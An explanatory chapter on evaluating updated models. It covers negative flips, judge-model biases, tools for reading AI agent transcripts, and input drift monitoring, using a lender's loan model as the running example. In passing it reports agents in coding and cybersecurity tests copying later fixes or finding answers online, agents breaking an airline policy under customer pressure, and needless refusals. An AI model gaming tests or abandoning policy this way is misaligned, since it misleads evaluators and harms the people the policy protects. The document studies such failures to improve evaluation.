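Retired borrowers are a tenth of all borrowers but account for 35% of the new errors. McNemar's statistic for them is 60² / 80 = 45, far too high to result from picking the worst of three slices. The lender could keep the old version for retired applicants, which would reduce total errors to 590.

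Updates to language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu give the example of a school math problem about a teacher who has 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. The older version of Qwen correctly answered $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, the earnings from 13 classes, apparently because it counted the weekday classes for only one day.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Qwen the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with 306 questions improving and 254 getting worse. In law, more questions got worse than improved. Cacioli counted a shift of two answers in ten as a change, which is a lenient threshold. If a model gets a question right half the time, chance alone produces a shift that large in about half of comparisons. But the median shift among the questions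 counted as changed was nine answers in ten, which chance can't explain. Both models were small, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller, so the pattern may be weaker in larger upgrades.

Sheng and Lu tried to limit the errors introduced by a model update by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. They estimated the risk from signals such as the new model's confidence. Only one of the three updates they highlight had a clear net gain, because using the old model also loses some of the new model's fixes. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results.

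### Comparing free text with LLM Comparator

The lender also has a language model that drafts replies to applicants' letters. Two drafts can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, so there is no label to check them against. Developers often use another language model, called a judge model, to decide which of two answers is better.

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool for exploring such ratings. The process starts with a set of prompts, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, each tagged with a category such as "coding" or "email writing". A new model, A, and a baseline, B, both answer every prompt.

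The judge then rates each pair on a seven-point scale, from 1.5 for "A is much better" to −1.5 for "B is much better", and explains the rating. In the main example, it rates each pair six times, three times with A's answer first and three times with B's. The tool averages the six ratings and by default counts an average above 0.25 as a win for A, one below −0.25 as a win for B, and anything between as a tie. Suppose the ratings are 1, 1 and 0.5 with A first, and 0, −0.5 and −0.5 with B first. The average is 0.25, which counts as a tie. Two equally good answers could also produce a tie, so the analyst has to look at the individual ratings to see that this judge tended to favor whichever answer came first.

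A histogram shows the averages for all prompts, and a chart shows the average score and win rate for each category, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals matter because many differences are small. A win rate of 54% on 400 prompts with no ties has an interval from about 49% to 59%, so the two models may be equally good.

Another panel groups the judge's reasons. A language model condenses the reasons for each verdict into short points and proposes labels for common themes, such as "is more concise". The tool converts the points and labels into lists of numbers and matches each point to any labels that are similar enough, so a point can have several labels or none. The process repeats on the unmatched points until there are ten labels. The panel then shows how often the judge gave each reason for preferring A and for preferring B.

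Kahng and colleagues tested the grouping on ten pairs of models, using a separate language model as the reference. The overlap between the tool's matches and the reference was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. By the same reference, the panel's ten labels covered only 43% of the judge's written reasons. Those reasons may also not reflect how the judge chose. For example, a judge that prefers long answers might write that an answer is "more helpful".

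The two models' answers take up most of the screen, side by side, with the words they share in green. The analyst can list phrases that one model uses much more often than the other, or write a small rule that counts words or detects bulleted lists. In one scenario, based on real use with the details changed, a new model had a win rate of 54% against a baseline. The judge often described the new model's answers as more detailed and more up to date, while the baseline's answers often contained "I'm sorry but". The engineer worried that the new model apologised less because it was making things up, and the judge's ratings could not show whether it was.

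### What people did with the tool

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool in sessions of about 45 minutes, which included an interview and a tutorial. The participants worked on comparisons they had recently run. Two began by reading examples at length. One wanted to check the judge because it was sometimes wrong, and the other hid the scores and tried to predict them. Three searched for faults they already knew about, such as needless refusals and openings like "here is".

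The groups of reasons helped some participants investigate the outputs faster. One participant had been searching for "sorry" by hand. When they filtered by the reason "Avoids harmful content", the tool listed "I'm sorry" among the typical phrases. Another noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, saw that many of the reasons were about conciseness, and counted the words in the answers. Some answers were irrelevant and only one or two words long.

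In a survey of 26 regular users, 18 said they often read individual prompts and answers. Twenty-two were satisfied with the tool for reading, but only 12 were satisfied with it for finding patterns. Neither study checked whether users' conclusions about the models were right. All the participants worked at the company that built the tool.

The released version of Google's *LLM Comparator* can also compare two prompts for the same model, which would suit a lender that rents its model and can change only the instructions. *CLEAR*, by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, describes a later tool that turns a judge's comments on individual answers into a list of recurring faults, with a count for each.

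### Lexara and its disputed recommendations

Some outputs have a structure that software can compare directly. *LEXARA* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) presents a tool for testing language models that answer questions about data with a chart and short text. Lexara scores each output against an expected answer and gives partial credit. For example, if the expected answer is a line chart, an area chart showing the right data gets 50 out of 100 for chart type.

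The analyst sees the expected and actual charts side by side. A difference view compares the code that defines them, and another view breaks down the scores by labels such as chart type or the kind of ambiguity in the question. After each run, an overview recommends the best combination of model and prompt.

Six developers, designers and product managers at a large technology company used Lexara for two weeks and ran 38 experiments. One participant saw two charts that looked identical, although the score was below 100. The difference view showed that the charts had different tooltips, the small boxes that appear when a user points at part of a chart. Another participant switched to a different model after finding that the first had assigned data to the wrong parts of a chart.

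Participants did not always accept Lexara's recommendation. One objected to its choice of a "mini" model when their own tally favoured another. Another noticed small visual flaws that the scores did not reflect. In a separate check, the judge model gave a bar chart with no tooltips a fairly high score for interactivity, while human raters marked it down.

Palani and Setlur report that Lexara's average scores for charts put ten models in much the same order as the participants did (a correlation of 0.79). But the participants ranked the models after two weeks of looking at Lexara's scores, which may have influenced their rankings. The two people whose ratings validated the individual measures had also taken part in the two-week study. Rankings and ratings from people who had never used Lexara would provide a better test.

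### Judges that favour a position

A judge model's choice between two answers may depend on their order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time, a difference of 19 points.

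Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from run to run, with a reliability of 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position.

The size of the bias also depends on what the judge reads. In Norman and colleagues' test on chat answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model favoured one position in 795 pairs, and it was the second position in 794 of them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and on average 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the answers were swapped. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs. The lender therefore can't rely on a published figure and should measure the bias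 on its own letters.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore produce only ties. Suppose the lender does this for 300 letters. The new drafts win both times on 110, the old drafts win both times on 80, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 110. The analyst can treat those last 110 as ties and apply McNemar's formula to the rest, which gives 30² / 190 = 4.7 and a *p*-value of about 0.03.

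In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that it is often harmless when a model's verdict changes after the two texts are swapped. They had six small models compare texts that people had already ranked. On school reading passages, Gemma-3-12B gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs ranked farthest apart, but for only 57% of the closest pairs. A changed verdict on a close pair is much like a tie and hardly affects a ranking of many texts. Across the models, consistency on the farthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the models' rankings matched people's. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which could be due to chance.

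This is reassuring for someone who ranks 200 essays, but less so for the lender. Two versions of the same model often write drafts of similar quality, so most of the lender's pairs are close ones, where position matters most.

Scoring each answer separately, as Lexara does, prevents bias from the order of the answers, but the order within the scoring rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even with the least biased judge, changing the rubric's order changed which answer came top in 21–38% of cases.

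### Judges that favour length or their own style

Early judge models had a reputation for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their 21 judges, with correlations between length and verdict of at most about 0.01. They used only one set of instructions and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so results may differ in other set-ups. The lender can check its own judge by looking only at pairs of drafts with similar lengths. If the new version wins 60% of all pairs but 50% of these, its advantage depends on length or on something that comes with it, such as extra detail. Someone then has to read the longer drafts to see whether the detail is useful.

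A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. Norman and colleagues cite Panickssery and co-authors, who found that language models recognised and favoured their own writing. Lexara therefore recommends a judge from outside the families under comparison. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the same model wrote both answers, so this bias should not favour either one. A judge from another company also rated the answers to 50 questions and agreed only moderately with the first judge.

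People should check a sample of the verdicts as well, and simple agreement makes a judge look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a loan officer and the judge each prefer the new draft 70% of the time, and they agree on 80 of 100 pairs. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs by chance, so κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. In Norman and colleagues' main test, the judges matched human verdicts 79–85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement is too small to explain the whole gap, and some of it probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out.

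### One answer is only a sample

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer from each version is weak evidence. Suppose the old version handles a letter correctly 60% of the time and the new version 70%. With one draft from each, the old version will be right and the new one wrong in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of comparisons. An analyst would record each of these as a negative flip, although the new version is better on that letter.

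Turning off the randomness doesn't solve this. Cacioli compared two versions of Llama, another family of language models, with it off and found 329 questions on which the result changed. With ten random answers per question, 83 of these showed no reliable change. The ten-answer comparison also found 425 questions that did change, and the single answers had missed 179 of them. Its threshold was lenient, so some of the 179 may be noise.

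The lender can estimate the noise by comparing two sets of drafts from the old version. If these differ in quality on 40 of 300 letters, and drafts from the old and new versions differ on 45, the update has changed little. For letters where a mistake would be serious, the analyst should generate perhaps ten drafts from each version and compare how often each version makes mistakes.

### Differences chosen after looking

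Tools like LLM Comparator can show differences due to chance, just as a search through many slices can. This is most likely in the list of phrases, because the tool compares thousands of phrases and puts the most extreme ones at the top.

Here too, the lender can set aside half of its data before anyone looks at the results. Suppose the analyst explores the other half and suspects that the new version writes worse replies to people who have lost their jobs. The analyst writes this down, finds all the letters from such people in the unseen half, and has two loan officers compare the drafts without knowing which version wrote them or what the judge decided. If the officers prefer the old drafts on 14 letters and the new ones on 12, the suspicion has little support, even if the pattern looked clear on the screen.

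## Reading the long records that AI agents leave

Suppose the lender has an AI agent that confirms applicants' incomes. For each application, the agent is supposed to open the payslip and bank statements, look up the employer in a company register and record an income. The lender knows the true income for 200 old applications, and the agent gets 180 of them right. In one of the correct runs, it compared the payslip with three months of bank statements. In another, it failed to open the statements and copied the income from the application form. Both runs count as correct, but in the second the agent would have recorded the income on the form even if it were false.

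To tell the two runs apart, the analyst needs their transcripts. A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, its tool calls and their results. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a request to open a file. Transcripts can be very long. Commercial agents now run for hours or even days on a task, according to the description of *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a 2026 NeurIPS workshop.

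### What a final score hides

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleading scores. Some scores were too high because agents in coding tests copied the fix from a later version of the project, or agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in blog posts. Others were too low because the agent lacked a tool it needed or the grading software had a bug.

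Their own example is τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle requests from a simulated airline customer while following a policy document. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all five attempts, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task would score 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Judge models read the transcripts of 13 agents to find faulty tasks, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents had scored about 1.6% on the faulty ones. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the score. The increase is therefore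 meaningful only if the tasks really were faulty, and another team had already found many of the same problems.

Two agents with similar scores may also fail in different ways. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke it in these tasks about four times as often.

### What a transcript contains

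*View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026) reports that a coding agent's transcript can exceed ten thousand lines. Besides the user's requests and the agent's replies, the transcript contains the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and instructions inserted by the surrounding software. It also marks where the agent launched a sub-agent, a separate agent to do part of the work, and where a compaction occurred, meaning the software replaced earlier messages with a summary because the conversation had become too long. Tool results usually take up most of the text, so the agent's decisions are scattered among file contents and program output.

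The written reasoning can show what an agent intended, but it is text the model produced, not a translation of its internal activity, so it may leave out what drove a decision.

Zhang and Agrawala's program turns a transcript into three views. The full view has every message and tool result, with numbered lines. A shorter view reduces each tool call to one line and gives the line numbers where the details are. The third view shows only the passages that match a search, each labelled by role. If the lender's analyst searches for "31,000", for example, the labels show whether the agent read that figure in a document or wrote it in its own result. The program numbers the lines before it creates the views, so a line number in any view leads to the right place in the full one.

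The program discards some records before it creates the full view, including failed requests to the model and reminders inserted by the software, although Zhang and Agrawala call that view lossless. An analyst who wants to know why an agent stalled may need the original file.

They tested the views on a language model that read one agent's transcripts and wrote advice for its later runs. The model used 46–66% fewer tokens with the views than when it read the original files. The agent's success rate was also higher in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points. These gains are less certain, because the smallest is two tasks out of 168 and the researchers ran each final test only once. They did not test whether the views help people.

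### How Transect turns a transcript into a report

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the software developer Meridian Labs. The analyst first describes the task and defines categories of activity. For the lender's agent, these might be "reading documents", "checking the employer", "dealing with an error" and "writing the result". The analyst can reuse these definitions for every run of that task. Transect then works in five stages.

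**Ingest.** Transect converts the transcript to a standard format and numbers the model's outputs in order. Each output is called a turn, and turns form the horizontal axis of the report. The axis shows only their order, so two neighbouring turns may be a second or an hour apart.

**Select.** The analyst chooses a task and one or more attempts at it. By default, Transect picks the earliest successful attempt, so an analyst looking for failures has to change this setting.

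**Scan.** Programs called scanners extract information from the transcript. Structural scanners collect recorded facts, such as the number of tokens in each turn, messages from people, and compactions, without using a language model. Judged scanners use a judge model to assign one of the analyst's categories to part of the run.

A structural scanner can miss an event that the transcript doesn't record. A judged scanner can also misinterpret what the transcript does record, partly because the judge may not receive all of it. The built-in activity scanner passes on at most 300 characters of each message by default. The sub-agent scanner normally uses only the instructions each sub-agent received, so it would label a sub-agent as doing literature work if it was asked to survey the literature but spent its run fixing code.

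Transect saves the results in tables, with a row for each turn, phase of activity or sub-agent. The analyst can reload these tables without calling the judge again, or combine tables from several runs.

**Render.** The report shows the activities, token use, sub-agents and human messages as rows above the same axis. An analyst who sees a change of activity soon after a compaction can open that phase and read excerpts from its turns. A language model also writes a headline and summary for each phase. Transect does not check this text, even when repeated judgements agree on the phase's label.

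### One research run with almost 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues used Transect on a run in which an agent received the research question of an unpublished paper and had to write its own paper. The main agent, or orchestrator, was Claude Opus 4.7. It made 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents, received 57 messages from a human operator and went through eight compactions. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents.

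The timeline began with a long setup, during which the operator often had to grant permissions. Most of the early literature reading came after that. In the middle, the orchestrator alternated between building tests, running them and trying to disprove its own results. The last part was mostly writing and reviewing the paper.

Transect also divided the tokens by activity, counting a sub-agent's tokens under the activity that launched it. This count includes new text the agents read and totals 14.5 million tokens.

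| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the paper | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

A judge model labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs with its main research activity. It labelled only two "Hypothesising", compared with 56 "Reflecting" and 27 "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the orchestrator was asking a sub-agent to work out theory for a method it had already proposed.

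This suggests that the agent spent little effort on new ideas, but the labels may understate that effort. Each output got a single label, so an idea inside a debugging message would not count. The labels also cover only the orchestrator, and sub-agents did most of the work.

Checking references against public registers gave evidence that didn't depend on activity labels. The check confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references and 60 of the 69 in the human-written paper. Another 18 of the agent's references had no match at all, compared with 4 in the human-written paper. Reviewers can then look up the unmatched references, since a missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented.

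Rows on a shared timeline can also make unrelated events look connected. A new phase began within ten steps of 28 of the operator's 57 messages, but this doesn't show that the messages changed what the agent was doing. The run had 129 phases in 580 outputs, or a new one every four or five outputs on average. If they had been evenly spaced, almost every message would have had a new phase within ten steps. Pilditch and colleagues suggest testing apparent connections by changing the set-up, for example by granting the permissions at the start, and running the agent again.

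### Searching transcripts with Docent

Transect suits an analyst who already has a set of categories. With Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, the analyst instead starts with a question about many runs. In the original version, the user described a behaviour, a language model checked every transcript for it, and the tool grouped the matches.

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* describes using this search to find that an agent in a cybersecurity test kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is stronger evidence than a label because the researchers corrected the suspected cause and the result changed.

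Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. Users now ask a coding agent to write an analysis plan with two types of steps. A query step selects or counts records and gives the same answer each time. A reading step gives a language model the selected records and a question.

For the lender, one query could select the 20 runs with a wrong income. A reading step would then call the model once for each run to ask what went wrong. A second query would collect the answers, and a final reading step would group them by cause. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a person can inspect every step and its results, and can require approval before a reading step runs.

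Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that this design is meant to address mistakes by coding agents that aren't apparent in the final output, such as picking convenient examples. An analyst who can see the steps might notice, for example, that a query had left out every run that crashed. However, the steps don't show whether the model answered a reading question correctly.

An analyst can find some things, such as how many runs timed out, with a query and no judge. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce attributes the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Showing that time-outs caused the drop would take another test with a longer time limit.

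### Tracing which step depended on which

The order of steps can also mislead a reader. If the lender's agent looks up the employer just before it writes the result, the reader may assume that the lookup affected the result.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) redraws a transcript as a graph of tool calls and the data they produced. The program links a piece of data to a later call if the call mentions its file name, web address or other identifier. When the only evidence is weaker, such as the same value appearing in both, the program records a possible link and has a language model review it. The graph keeps these links distinct from exact matches.

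In one example, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical atom. The graph showed several physical constants feeding into one intermediate value, which the agent then used in two further calculations. These related steps could be far apart in the transcript.

AgentTrails can also combine several runs. It compares tool calls by their tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, and merges those that are similar enough. Thicker lines mark links that appear in more runs. In a set of gene-analysis runs, the best-scoring run took a direct path through the data, and lower-scoring runs made extra calls outside that path.

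A missing link is weak evidence that a language model didn't use a file, because the model can use something it read earlier without naming the file. A link can also be wrong if the same number appears in two places by coincidence. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten transcripts but have not yet published a full evaluation.

### Automated reports across many runs

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, searches a whole collection of transcripts for patterns and writes a report. Scout agents read a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses. Investigator agents then test each hypothesis on the full collection, and the report includes only those they confirm, with a count and references to the transcripts.

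For example, an agent used Python code and answered an expert-level question incorrectly in 112 runs. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model, so a search for error messages would have missed the problem.

The count is not a recorded fact, because a language model classified which runs had the wrong mathematical model. The full collection also includes the scouts' sample, so the test partly reuses the data that suggested the pattern, which is the same flaw as checking a weak slice on the data where it was found.

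Manglik and colleagues tested whether reports help people improve an agent. They gave software engineers a report and a fixed amount of time to change the agent's instructions and tools. Some engineers received a report from Insights Generator and others received one from a simpler system built on Claude Code, but they didn't know which system had produced theirs.

| Test | Engineers per group | Original agent | With the simpler system's report | With Insights Generator's report |
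|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The difference between the two reports was statistically significant on the spreadsheets (*p* = 0.016) and just missed significance on the professional tasks (*p* = 0.053). Everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compared two particular reports for each test.

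It also had no group of engineers working without a report, so the gain of 30.4 percentage points on spreadsheets can't all be credited to Insights Generator. In a separate experiment, a coding agent improved a spreadsheet agent. Without any report or transcripts, it raised the success rate from 41–44% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, it raised the rate to 84%, so most of the improvement came from reworking the agent rather than from the reports.

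A report cost about $44 on average for two of the collections and about $174 for the long professional tasks. When the researchers limited spending on those tasks to $50 per report, any advantage the improved agents had over the original could be explained by chance.

### When the reader checks only the label

All these tools save time by letting people read less of the transcript. The main risk is that the reader reads only the label and assumes the transcript supports it. Suppose a judge labels 160 of the lender's 200 runs "employer checked", but in one of them the agent looked up a different company with a similar name. A manager who sees a bar at 80% has no reason to open that run.

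Links to the source make checking easier, provided someone follows them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and recommends making the judge cite the relevant lines. Citations help with false alarms but can't reveal behaviour the judge missed, since it never cited those lines.

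Repeating the judgement doesn't solve this either. In the research run, the judge labelled each output five times and chose the same research activity every time for 81.7% of outputs, so the labels were fairly stable. But a judge that misapplies "Hypothesising" can make the same mistake five times, just as a judge comparing two answers can favour the same position on every repeat. Using several judge models would help only if they made different mistakes. The judge here was also the same model as the agent it was labelling.

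Transect displays a warning when average agreement between repeats is above 95% or below 80%. Agreement may be very high because the judge responds to a category's name and ignores its definition. The analyst can test this by replacing the names with neutral codes and running the judge again. If many labels change, and more than change between ordinary repeats, the definitions need work. The labels may still be wrong even if they don't change.

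### Comparing labels with people's judgement

People have to read some of the transcripts to find out whether the labels are correct. Dubois and colleagues did this for refusals, cases in which an agent declines or avoids its task. They first searched for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry", but agents refused in too many different ways. They then gave a judge four categories to choose from, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal.

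On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, the judge chose the same category 99.0% of the time. For the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is an excellent result for a fairly clear-cut behaviour. After studying the results, the researchers reworded one category and checked the judge against the same samples. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on samples that weren't used to write the definitions.

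No such comparison exists for the activity labels in Transect's research run. Pilditch and colleagues say that judging whether the labels are valid would require labels from independent experts. Those experts may disagree. When twelve experts rated 23 findings from Insights Generator and the simpler system, their agreement was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend several raters for subjective qualities. They also list basic open questions, such as how many samples a check needs and how much worse judges get as transcripts grow longer.

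The lender can do its own check. Suppose a judge flags 20 of the 200 runs for copying the income from the application form. The analyst should read all 20 and a random sample of the other 180. If a sample of 60 shows no copying, up to seven of the 120 unread runs could still contain it, at 95% confidence. A structural scanner can narrow the search by listing the runs in which the agent never managed to open a bank statement.

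## Watching a model's inputs and outputs over time

The lender tested its loan model on 10,000 borrowers whose outcomes it already knew. Next year's applicants may be different, and the lender won't know all their outcomes for twelve months. Meanwhile, an analyst can watch for drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers.

### Three kinds of drift

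The distribution of a model's inputs, P(*x*), can change over time, which is often called feature drift. For example, if a lender advertises to students, the average income on its application forms will fall, although a student with a given income and debts may be no riskier than before.

The share of borrowers who default, P(*y*), may also change, say from 10% to 20%. The relation between features and default, P(*y* | *x*), may change too, which is called concept drift. For example, if interest rates rise, people who earn £31,000 and have missed two payments may default more often than similar people did last year. These changes often occur together, since riskier applicants and a riskier economy both raise the share of defaults.

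An analyst can detect a change in the applicants right away, because doing so requires only the model's inputs. Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes also requires labels (*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, 2025).

An analyst can sometimes detect a change in the share of defaults without labels. When 10% of applicants defaulted, the loan model with a cut-off of 0.5 flagged 60% of defaulters and 3.3% of sound borrowers, or 9% of everyone. If defaulters still resemble past defaulters but make up 20% of applicants, the model will flag 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 3.3%, or about 15%. The analyst can work backwards from the share of flags to estimate the share of defaults. But if the same people apply and more of them default, the model will still flag 9%, and the estimate will stay at 10%.

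Inputs can also change when applicants haven't. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new credit company looks up everyone's file for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier. Such a change calls for correcting the data, whereas a real change in applicants may call for retraining the model.

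### How to build a monitoring chart

A monitoring chart compares recent cases with cases from a reference period, such as the lender's original 10,000 applications. The analyst chooses a window, perhaps a week or a month, and computes how much the cases in each window differ from the reference cases. The chart plots one point per window, with a horizontal line at the level that triggers an alarm.

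In credit scoring, the most widely used statistic is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of cases in the reference period, *q*, with its share in the window, *p*:

PSI = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

Suppose 80% of applicants in the reference period were returning customers and 20% were new. This month, the shares are 60% and 40%. The index is

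(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.196

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules are hard to justify statistically. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other, as when the lender adds a new loan purpose to its form. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here it is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the two periods share 80% of their distribution.

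An analyst should chart the features as well as the average score. If one feature moves towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average score may barely change.

### Harmless alarms and harmful flat lines

The index of 0.196 doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. If the model is wrong about 7% of both returning and new customers, its error rate stays at 7% under the new mix. If it is wrong about 5% of returning customers and 15% of new ones, its error rate rises from 7% to 9%, but the index is the same.

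Now suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but rising rents cause more of them to default. Among the 9,100 borrowers the model rates as safe, defaults rise from 400 to 1,000. Accuracy falls from 93% to 87%, and recall from 60% to 37.5%. Every index on the chart stays at zero because the inputs and scores haven't changed.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated this kind of failure using a survey about mental health in the technology industry. Their classifier predicted whether people had sought treatment, and its most important input was how much their mental health interfered with work. In 20 steps, the researchers halved the strength of the relation between this input and seeking treatment. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69, but none of three kinds of input monitor gave a reliable alarm, because the simulation was designed to leave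 the inputs unchanged. The result shows how much precision a model can lose without a change in its inputs, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Importance weighting can estimate current accuracy by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs. In the example with error rates of 5% and 15%, returning customers get a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and new customers a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The estimated error rate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 5% + 0.2 × 2 × 15% = 9%, which is correct as long as the relation between features and default hasn't changed.

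Another method estimates the number of errors from the scores. If the scores are calibrated, predicting default for an applicant with a score of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being wrong. Adding up these chances for the lender's 10,000 borrowers gives about 707 expected errors, close to the actual 700. The match is partly luck, because the scores imply too few false alarms (266 instead of 300) and too many missed defaults (441 instead of 400). The method also assumes that the scores stay as well calibrated as before, which would not hold if the relation between the inputs and default changed.

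Both estimates can be badly wrong if the analyst mistakes a data fault for a change in people. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which users will cancel a music streaming service. They either made less active users more common or set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, as a failed database join might. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

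| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed, not the outcome. Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When both changes happened, assuming no change gave the best of the three estimates.

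Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline, reproducing them on old labelled cases, and reweighting those cases to account for the change in users. In their tests, this generally improved the estimates. The lender can also use this method to see how much accuracy it would regain by fixing each fault, but only for faults that its systems record.

Developers often have no labels for a language model's outputs, so they watch automatic quality scores instead. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), including earlier turns of a conversation made models less accurate, while some of these scores rose. A measure of consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after the models had lost most of their accuracy.

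### False alarms and the length of the window

Suppose 100 people apply each day and the lender charts the population stability index (PSI) for 300 features, each with ten equal bins. If nothing has changed, the number of applicants multiplied by the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. Each feature's daily PSI therefore averages about 0.09 and exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time, so an analyst who uses 0.1 as the alarm threshold would get about 100 false alarms a day.

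With a ten-day window of 1,000 applicants, the average falls to 0.009 and false alarms at 0.1 almost disappear. But the longer window responds more slowly. If the share of new customers jumps from 20% to 40% overnight, the rolling window still contains mostly applicants from before the change, and the index doesn't reach 0.1 until the seventh day. A one-day fault would raise it to only 0.002. The lender could use both windows, with a higher alarm level for the daily one.

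Significance tests account for the size of the window, but in large samples they flag trivial shifts. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a shift from 50% men to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, which gives a *p*-value of 0.15% even though no lender would rebuild a model because of it. Testing hundreds of features also requires correcting for multiple comparisons, as does searching through many slices.

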